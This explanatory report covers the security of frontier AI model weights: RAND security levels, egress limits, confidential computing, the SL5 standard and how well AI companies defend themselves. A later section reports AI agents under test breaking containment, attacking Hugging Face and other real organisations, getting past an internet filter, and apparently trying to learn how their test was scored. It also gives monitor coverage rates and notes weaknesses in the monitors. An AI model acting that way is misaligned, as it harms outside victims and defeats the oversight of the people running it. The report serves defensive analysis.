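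Lohn doubts that one answer will cover every kind of attack. He lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict, and expects it to improve some aspects, worsen others and leave some unchanged. According to the summary of his findings in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), AI may help engineers design systems with fewer flaws, but it will probably also lead companies to build more products, and more complicated ones, that need defending.

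### Why some defenders may gain while others lose

A software maker can find a flaw in an afternoon, but its customers remain exposed until they install the patch. Murphy and Stone distinguish leading-edge organisations, which invest heavily in security and can change their systems quickly, from trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software and small security teams. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Haigh now advises organisations to identify and deal with flaws within hours.

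Weak security has often been a reasonable risk, because there are more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals to attack them. Suppose an attack on a small manufacturer takes $20,000 of skilled labour and brings in $5,000 on average, so few criminals would attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even though the manufacturer's defences are as good as before. Murphy and Stone expect many companies to spend more on security only after suffering serious damage.

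They also expect AI to help attackers develop working attacks sooner. A slow company therefore can't become safe by copying today's best defenders, because by the time it catches up it will have less time to fix each flaw. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also warned in 2025 that emerging AI capabilities could tip the balance towards attackers.

Leading companies have a better chance of reaching the part of the curve where defence gains. They can search their software for flaws before releasing it and hire people to fix what they find. For example, Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before release. Murphy and Stone think similar companies may soon use teams of AI agents to check all the software they rely on.

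Early access to the most capable models could widen the gap between leading and trailing organisations, at least for a few months. In AISI's tests, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months on narrow cyber tasks and about seven on simulated network attacks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI had estimated the lag at six to ten months in 2025. A company with access to a restricted model gains from this delay if it can fix its systems before attackers have an equivalent, but not if it takes a year to install the fixes.

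Developers of advanced AI have the money and expertise to be among the best defended organisations, but money alone doesn't guarantee good security. Hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft in 2023, and a US government review partly blamed the company's "inadequate" security culture. An AI developer may also depend on suppliers with much weaker defences. It can reduce that risk by keeping suppliers' equipment and accounts separate from the systems that hold the weights.

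### A warning about encryption

AI can also weaken defences by helping people solve mathematical problems that encryption relies on. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems now in use. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that the agency told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to stronger standards.

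In a joint statement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies backed a US call to upgrade encryption systems, according to the Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The NSA and two other US government bodies said in a separate statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. Neither the government nor the companies published details of the weaknesses, so outsiders can't judge how serious they are. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the theoretical one that Anthropic had published that week.

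The recommended replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist both ordinary computers and the more powerful quantum computers still in development. Upgrading can be slow and expensive, and the NSA advised agencies to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately. Even the new methods may need further work, as Anthropic published a way quantum computers might attack post-quantum encryption, though such threats remain largely hypothetical, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

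A weakness in a common encryption method could help attackers more than an ordinary software flaw would. One discovery could affect every system that uses the method, while defenders would have to replace it system by system. The same discovery could also weaken several layers of one company's security at once if they all depended on that method.

The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A thief who steals an encrypted copy of a company's model weights may therefore eventually be able to use them. Weights lose much of their value as newer models overtake them, so the danger would be greatest if the thief could decrypt them within months. Diplomatic cables or the identities of spies, by contrast, may stay sensitive for decades.

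## How could model weights be kept behind a few monitored access points?

Most plans for protecting model weights build on RAND (2024), which describes the defences a company would need against five increasingly capable classes of attacker. The design centres on narrowing access to the weights and monitoring the access that remains.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff at AI companies, who helped estimate how likely each class of attacker would be to carry out each of the 38 attack methods against a technology company with only basic security. The methods fall into nine categories, ranging from running unauthorised code to recruiting insiders. RAND then placed each defence at the lowest security level where attackers could realistically use the method it counters.

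| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, central management of encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
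| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, encryption in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND offers the lists as a starting point for security teams. The experts agreed far more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Outsiders have little evidence to settle this because most such operations never become public.

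An analyst might estimate that a flaw giving control of the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already knows the flaw can exploit it again for much less. The ratio of a company's defence costs to a state's attack costs may therefore be worse than the price of each tool suggests.

### What each measure takes away

Keeping fewer copies of the weights removes the poorly guarded ones. At SL2, a company keeps weights off staff laptops and tracks every copy on its network. At SL3, it moves the weights to dedicated machines under central control. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers at some developers still had weights on their laptops.

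Even a company that tries to keep few copies of a model's weights needs many once the model is in use. Suppose each AI chip has room for 200 gigabytes of weights. A 2-terabyte model then fills ten chips, so a service running on 10,000 chips holds 1,000 working copies. The company can't have fewer without serving fewer customers. But it can put all the copies in the same kind of locked-down machine, so that its security team has one design to inspect instead of several.

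The more people who can read the weights, the more likely it is that at least one of them will help a thief. If each has a one in a thousand chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 63% with 1,000 people and 3% with 30. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless companies drastically cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

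Better interfaces make the disagreement less important, because few people who work with a model need to read its weights. A researcher testing a model's knowledge of chemistry, for example, only has to send questions and collect answers. At SL3, such staff use a small program that offers a few simple operations and is built to resist copying. The security researcher Mark Dowd, quoted by RAND, gives a practitioner's version of the formal case for narrowing access. He said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and finding a bug in it is a detail.

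Limits on staff also help against outsiders, since an intruder with an engineer's stolen login can do only what the engineer could. RAND's SL3 adds an insider-threat programme, monitoring of everyone who interacts with the weights, and honeypots, which are decoys that expose anyone who touches them. At SL4 the company also occasionally tests some employees' integrity. These measures make the company more likely to catch someone who abuses an access point, though they don't close any.

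Disconnecting the weights from the internet removes every route that needs a remote connection. For SL5, RAND recommends keeping the weights on a completely separate network except when they are being used to serve customers, and preventing even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Attackers then have to go through staff, deliveries or physical access to the building. This is harder but still possible, as Stuxnet showed by reaching Iranian equipment that was not connected to the internet.

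Some of these protections against theft make sabotage more damaging. At SL5, the company is not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault, so an outage could last longer. It also has no backup method for recovering its encryption keys, so losing a key could mean losing the data that key protects.

### Encryption while the model runs

Companies routinely encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to use the decrypted weights to run the model. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside protected hardware, ideally the AI chip itself.

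The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with that key. The system holding the decryption key for the weights checks the signature and releases the decryption key only to a genuine chip running approved software. The chip then blocks the rest of the computer from accessing the memory it will use, decrypts the weights there, runs the model and encrypts any data it sends out.

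An intruder who controls the host computer, or an administrator at the cloud provider, should then see only encrypted data. This removes a large part of the attack surface, because the host runs a lot of software unrelated to the model. The model's owner still has to trust the approved software and the chip's design, and prevent physical tampering with the chip.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) find in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that commercial chips still fall short of what SL5 needs. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on the computer's main processor rather than the AI chip itself. Manufacturers also do not claim to protect against physical attacks.

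Operations that are harmless alone might leak data in combination, so approving each one separately isn't enough. One proposed remedy is for the chip's firmware, its built-in software, to check whole sequences of operations. Another is to allow only larger blocks of code that the company has verified in advance. Chip designers need years to add security features, so AI developers have to request them well in advance.

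### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote a preliminary draft of a standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI developers. The draft is dated March 2026 and was published in May. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

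The standard is designed for an attacker with resources comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, plus the infrastructure and access a state has built up over decades. If defence had a 3:1 cost advantage, a company would need to spend about $330 million to make such an operation cost $1 billion. Nobody knows whether the standard would achieve that ratio.

The design has two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer boundary surrounds the SL5 Network, which has no connection to outside networks but can link several sites through encrypted lines. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

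The SL5 Network includes Weight Enclaves, which contain the machines that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run there, and engineers cannot write and run code interactively. Experiments that AI models design run in confined environments elsewhere in the network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and staff must carry any larger transfer on encrypted drives.

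The buildings resemble the secure facilities where governments handle intelligence. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and only those with the company's highest clearance can go in without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times. The standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Racks holding the most sensitive systems need shielding that cuts the power of radio signals by a factor of ten billion (100 decibels), because electronic equipment can leak information through its emissions.

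Besides stealing a model, an attacker could sabotage it by planting malicious examples in its training data, which a limit on outgoing data would not prevent. The standard therefore requires all outside data to go to a separate staging area, where automated systems screen it and people review what those systems flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that today's screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

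Isolation also makes unauthorised use much harder for outsiders, because the SL5 Network offers no public service to log in to. Employees and AI agents inside the network can still misuse the model. The draft treats a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider, but leaves measures specific to that threat for later versions.

### How long a copy takes to leave

The limit on outgoing data, or egress limit, is central to the design. It determines the shortest time in which a thief could remove a full copy of the model. For a 2-terabyte model, for example, that time is 16 trillion bits divided by the permitted rate. Model sizes and permitted rates vary from company to company.

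| Outgoing rate | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 32 megabits per second | 5.8 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 1 kilobit per second | About 500 years |

Slowing a transfer also gives the security team more time to notice it. Suppose monitoring has a 2% chance per day of exposing a theft in progress. A thief who needs 4.4 hours will almost certainly finish unnoticed, but one who needs 185 days has only about a 2% chance of doing so. By then the company may have replaced the model with a better one.

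With an egress limit, unlike with patching, the defender doesn't need to know how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. In the models of software flaws, a defender remained exposed as long as new flaws kept appearing. A limit enforced by separate hardware can hold even when an unknown flaw gives a thief control of the servers behind it.

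That guarantee covers only the routes the limit applies to. Data could also leave through the management network administrators use to control the machines, or through electromagnetic emissions. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argues that shielding and other additions could hold unmonitored leakage from a server rack or group of racks to the order of kilobits per second, and that the price of the components is not an obstacle. At 1 kilobit per second, a single rack would take about 500 years to leak the model. A thousand racks leaking at that rate would together take 185 days, so the company has to consider total leakage.

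A limit on outgoing data also needs a safety margin, because a thief may be able to compress the weights below their nominal size, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns.

### A busy public model

A volume cap alone cannot protect the weights of a busy public model, because the cap has to leave room for the model's normal output. Suppose, again for illustration, that a company sells access to the model and the service sends out a million tokens per second at 4 bytes each. That is 4 megabytes, or 32 megabits, per second, which adds up to 2 terabytes in about 6 days. A cap that allows this much traffic can't force a thief to take 185 days to copy the weights.

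An internal model with few users is much easier to protect. If 200 researchers each receive an average of 5 tokens per second around the clock, the total output is 1,000 tokens per second, and sending out 2 terabytes of weights at that rate would take about 16 years. Even with a limit of ten times normal traffic, the theft would take more than a year and a half.

This difference may explain part of a dispute among RAND's experts. Some considered limits on output extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, which fits internal use. Others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use, which fits a public service. But internal use can also produce a lot of output. A company running 100,000 AI agents that each produce 10 tokens per second has as much output as the public service.

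The SL5 standard deals with this partly by reducing what crosses the boundary. Models often write long chains of reasoning before answering, and the enclave can discard the reasoning and send only the answer. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the output, the public service's 6 days would become about 58. The enclave could also send out a brief plan for less capable models elsewhere in the network to carry out.

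The protection also depends on where the company places the limit. In the earlier example, a service on 10,000 chips held 1,000 copies of the model, one on each group of ten chips. If the million tokens per second are spread evenly, each copy produces only 1,000. With a limit on each group's output, a thief who controlled one group would need about 16 years to extract the weights. But the groups would probably run the same software, so one flaw might expose many of them at once. If it exposed all of them and the thief could combine their output, the time would fall back to about 6 days.

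Text usually compresses better than weights, which allows a tighter limit on outgoing data. If the service compressed its answers to a quarter of their size, the 6 days needed to send out the weights would become about 23. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further by having the most capable model answer short questions from a weaker model, which writes the text that customers see. If each request needed 10 bits from the capable model instead of 100 tokens, sending out 2 terabytes of weights would take about five years at 10,000 requests per second. Customers would probably get worse answers, though, because a weaker model would be writing them.

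Companies can also check what the permitted traffic contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that Anthropic uses egress limits. The paper recommends combining such limits with identity checks and a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request, which stops a server from sending data without a request. It also proposes inference verification, which tests whether the outgoing text is what the model would have produced.

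Such checks make it harder to hide weights among ordinary answers, but they can't reduce the risk to zero. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a way to test the traffic after every response while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. According to the paper, a thief could still leak data slowly enough to escape notice for some time. Slowing the thief down is still valuable when the target is 2 terabytes of weights, but of little use when it is a short secret.

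### When size stops helping

Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich argue in the IAPS report that weights are unusually easy to defend because of their size. RAND adds that most people who use a model don't need to read the whole weights file, so a company can withhold it from them without stopping their work.

An egress limit that delays the theft of weights for half a year wouldn't noticeably delay the theft of algorithmic insights. Thiergart notes that these secrets can be just a couple of lines of code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that someone could reveal one in a brief conversation, or learn it by glancing at a screen.

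The weights' large size protects them only if a thief has to move the whole file. Someone who already has an encrypted copy, for example on a drive lost in transit between sites, needs only the key. A typical 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second to send even at 1 kilobit per second. The company therefore has to protect the key with special hardware instead of relying on the egress limit. The encryption method also has to remain sound, which is why the NSA's recent warning matters.

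The advantage is also smaller for smaller models. At 1 megabit per second, an attacker could extract a 100-gigabyte model in about 9 days instead of 185. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the protected model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and that a company otherwise needs other controls. The size of the file also doesn't help against distillation.

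Weights are harder to guard in use than in storage. In the 10,000-chip example, each chip holds a tenth of the model in decrypted form, and technicians have to install, repair and dispose of all 10,000. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich think today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its power use or emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. Independent researchers can't easily check this, because the manufacturers keep the designs private.

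Shared suppliers may be the most serious weakness. Under the SL5 standard, AI chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and that firmware enforces the chip's other protections. This is a sensible defence against intruders, but it makes the company depend on the manufacturer's security. If an attacker compromised the manufacturer, several supposedly independent layers of the company's security could fail together at every site that used the same chips.

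The standard requires buying encryption devices from two suppliers, which reduces this risk, but doing the same for the most advanced AI chips is much harder because few companies make them. Cables, cooling and power equipment add further dependencies. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich recommend that Western governments identify the important components that now come from China and move their production to more trusted places. They also point out that responsibility for these risks is often divided among several vendors, which makes the risks easier to neglect.

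### What is still missing

Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a figure for the egress limit, and a suitable one may be hard to reconcile with training across several sites, which normally requires frequent, large exchanges of data between them. If each exchange involved 2 terabytes, a limit of 1 megabit per second would allow about two a year. In their draft, they mention carrying drives between sites once a day as a possible alternative for some kinds of training, but call the idea speculative.

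It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. The draft proposes background checks modelled on the US government's, repeated every 13 months for people in the most sensitive jobs, but a company can't consult intelligence files. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor employees. Thiergart also said in her 2025 talk that government clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. The draft lets a company's security chief certify the company's own buildings, and its authors are unsure how much assurance that gives.

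In the talk, Thiergart left open whether a model can serve users at all under SL5 conditions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that it can, and that companies could build suitable data centres today with proven technology. The design splits the system into separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components.

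This is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible, but it concerns a much more limited service. The data centre would have few outside connections, fixed software and little physical access. RAND recommends such a service for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says the next steps are detailed design and prototypes. The proposal makes a good case that a small, specialised service could reach SL5, but does not show that a company could run a popular chatbot in the same way.

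No government has issued a complete security standard for AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) explains that these centres may need their own standard because they hold costly infrastructure, weights, algorithms and training data on a scale that attracts highly capable states. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) have begun the official work with *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which the institute already has security guidance, and look for threats that this guidance misses.

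The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to a related project. A company that closes most of its digital access points will also need that project's guidance, because attackers who can't get in over a network have good reason to try a supplier or an employee instead.

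## How well do AI companies' defences hold today?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. A company at SL3 should be able to protect its weights from criminal gangs and most insiders, but not from a capable intelligence service that prioritises stealing them.

The newspaper attributed the rating to two people it did not name. Reuters could not verify it, according to a Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. One named expert, Brianna Rosen, agrees with the rating. She is a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, and she said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Rosen is now research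 director at IAPS, according to the Greek news site newmoney, and IAPS argues for stronger security. Newmoney also notes that the rating describes how well the companies could resist an attack, not whether anyone has stolen a model.

All this is weak evidence for the exact level of security, because outsiders can't check the reviews. There is stronger evidence that neither company could reliably stop a capable state, because Anthropic had already said so in August.

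In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed that most AI developers were between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale (Ladish, 2024). Little seems to have changed on that scale since then. A company can improve its security a great deal without moving up a level, because attackers keep getting better tools and it has to improve just to stay where it is. Anthropic's security team, for example, had grown from two part-time staff in 2022 to a few dozen people by the time of the talk.

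### What the companies claim

Anthropic protects its most capable models under its own ASL-3 Security Standard, which requires less protection against insiders than RAND's similarly named SL3. The standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the insider threats it covers. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state has compromised. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which would fit Rosen's assessment.

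In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not states that combine several new zero-days in one attack. It adds that no leading developer can yet stop such attackers (see the security blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's statement about itself deserves more weight than its statement about other developers, because it knows its own defences far better and has little to gain from admitting weakness.

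The same document lists ten measures that protect the weights, including a limit on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and a rule that staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic is therefore already narrowing and monitoring access roughly as RAND recommended. But it redacted its caveats on six of the ten measures without saying which six, so outsiders don't know how well the controls work.

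In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. The roadmap also describes Anthropic's experiments with isolated networks, which SL5 requires. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years, by which time it thinks powerful AI may exist. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the physical security that an isolated network would need.

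Anthropic has also built a prototype of inference verification, which checks whether the text its service produces came from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, it began cryptographically signing all its internal model traffic to detect tampering. The signatures have so far exposed one rare and harmless fault, which is encouraging, but detecting a thief who is trying to hide would be much harder.

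The main security goal in Anthropic's roadmap is to harden its internal systems broadly by July 2027. The company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company describes its roadmap goals as "no hard commitments".

Less is known about OpenAI. In 2025, people at the company described its security measures to the Financial Times, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Babel. They said OpenAI kept much of its technology on computers disconnected from the internet, limited who could learn about new algorithms and controlled entry to some rooms with fingerprint scans. To protect its weights, it blocked all internet connections it had not specifically approved. Some of these measures go beyond SL3, but the rating also depends on protection against bribery and tampered deliveries.

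### Why so few thefts are known

Few people are publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading model, as Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The leaks from Meta and Mistral that RAND counted both seem to have begun with someone who had received the weights legitimately. Known thefts may be rare because defences work, because few capable attackers have tried, or because victims kept quiet or never noticed.

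The public record is better evidence of how well defences hold against criminals than against states. A gang that stole a famous model would probably try to sell it, demand a ransom or boast about it, so the theft would become known. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ got into the chipmaker Nvidia by deceiving people, without needing any zero-days, and took source code and 71,000 employees' login details. That theft soon became public. The lack of similar news about leading AI models is therefore some evidence that companies can keep such groups away from their weights.

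An intelligence service would have good reason to keep a theft secret. Ladish says that most attacks by states are never detected. He bases this on leaked lists of the NSA's targets, most of which do not appear in public reports of attacks. But some victims may have detected an attack without disclosing it, so the comparison shows only that most of these attacks were not made public.

The lack of public reports of states stealing models proves little. Suppose states have stolen ten. If victims notice one theft in five and disclose a quarter of those, each theft has a 5% chance of becoming public, and the chance that the public has heard of none of them is about 60%. If victims notice four thefts in five and disclose half of those, that chance falls to 0.6%. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence services knows which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

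States may also have tried less hard to steal weights than people assume. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of many cases of distillation, which needs no break-in. And a thief may see little point in stealing a model if open-weight models will match it within months. But Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes other routes, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly and making distillation harder.

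At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their models' weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that China could erase the American lead in AI by stealing one advanced model. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the letters.

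Full answers would help show how often attackers try and how far they get, but they would not reveal thefts that the companies had missed. Companies have reasons to disclose as little as possible, since admitting a breach could frighten customers and show other attackers what works.

OpenAI's response to a breach in 2023 shows how much depends on a company's own judgement. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the intruder took details from an internal discussion forum but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities because it believed the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but it is hard for a company to rule out such a connection without access to intelligence, and because OpenAI did not report the breach, the government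 had no chance to check.

### When AI agents crossed the boundaries

The best public evidence about how boundaries work in practice comes from AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. In several cases in 2026, agents being tested or trained got past boundaries meant to contain them.

The largest case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents in an environment meant to isolate them from one another and from outside systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its August investigation that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

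According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

A software executive quoted in Cybernews's *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* says Hugging Face had to defend itself with open models because it couldn't get access to closed models that were capable enough. Restricting the best models to keep them from attackers may therefore also leave victims with weaker tools than the agents attacking them.

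Anthropic's failures lasted longer. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the models should have had no internet access during the tests, but an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Anadolu Agency reported that the affected tests dated back to April, so some of the activity may have gone unnoticed for more than three months.

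Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing 141,006 past test runs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company did so only after OpenAI's incident. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models and period the review covered, or whether it could now rule out other cases. Anthropic suspended hacking tests run by outside organisations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

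OpenAI reacted faster in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to limit its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India. The breach therefore went unnoticed for five days at most. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had better safeguards.

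In another case, in late July, AISI deliberately gave models internet access and ran one hacking exercise 122 times. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both running without their usual safeguards. A company therefore can't rely on an agent to stay within its task when no other controls keep it there.

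### How much the monitors see

Anthropic uses AI models to review samples of its internal traffic after the fact. According to the blog rud.is, these models check 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools, and the hacking incidents all occurred in the traffic checked at the 0.2% rate.

If the monitor checks exchanges at random, an agent that misbehaves in 100 exchanges has only an 18% chance of being checked in at least one of them at the 0.2% rate. At the 25% rate, the chance is 94% after just ten such exchanges. The monitor must also recognise the behaviour as harmful. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

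Some activity had no monitoring. In one case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. That agent started others, which ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, though monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive computers.

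People can also get past a monitored access point. In April 2026 a few contractors who labelled data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to models they had no permission to use, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights. Such a quick response limits the harm from unauthorised use, but it would have come too late if the contractors had been able to copy the weights during those two weeks.

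The Next Web's headline refers to a longer failure on the same platforms. For eleven months, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters that should have stopped about 50,000 contractors from getting help with biological weapons. It also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Defenders can avoid such unnoticed failures by having a separate system regularly check that each control still works.

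These failures suggest that fixed limits on outgoing data are more dependable than detection. In the nine days that OpenAI needed to trace the July attack, a thief sending 32 megabits per second could have removed a full copy of a 2-terabyte model and started on a second. At 1 megabit per second, the thief would have had about 5% of a copy, and even 100 unnoticed days would yield only about half. But a limit works only if the company applies it to every route, and the Anthropic tests had a connection that should have been closed.

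The incidents are much weaker evidence about theft by states. The agents started inside their developers' systems, while a foreign hacker has to get in first. The agents also targeted things other than their developers' weights, which the companies may guard far more closely than their test environments. On the other hand, a state can bribe employees, tamper with equipment and avoid detection for years. A company that took months to notice its own agents would probably struggle to notice a skilled spy, though none of these cases tested that.

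### Why the gap persists

IAPS points out that a breach harms national security and competitors as well as the company itself, so a company acting in its own interest will spend too little on security. Suppose a stolen model would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and a $200 million security programme would lower the chance of theft by five percentage points. The programme would save the developer only $50 million on average, which is less than it costs, even though it would save society as a whole $500 million.

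Rosen says stronger security could also delay new models, because it would mean isolating systems, limiting employees' access and tightening control of suppliers. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He admits he has no firm basis for the figure, but even a much smaller share would put a careful company at a disadvantage against rivals that spent the money on chips. He thinks existing incentives may be enough for companies to reach SL3, and perhaps for some to reach SL4, but not SL5.

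Even security projects compete with each other for staff and time at Anthropic. In May 2026, the company postponed work on an isolated research environment from May to September so that the same people could strengthen its ordinary defences first. That was probably sensible, since a company with basic gaps has more to gain from closing them, but it also means that the measures needed against states keep getting pushed back.

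Companies are building data centres very quickly. Security features are usually simpler and cheaper to include in the design than to add afterwards, and IAPS warns that some can't be added later at all. Energy shortages and slow permits are also pushing some construction outside the West, where IAPS expects data centres to be especially vulnerable. Anthropic says its attack surface grows whenever it starts using another provider's computers, because some providers have much better security than others. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres to its roadmap, as it prepared to build more of its own.

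Companies can't yet buy some of the defences they lack. For example, IAPS says that protecting AI chips from attackers who measure the chips' emissions needs more research, and suggests that governments fund it. In 2024, RAND estimated that the strongest measures would take about five years, so even on that schedule they would not be ready until about 2029.

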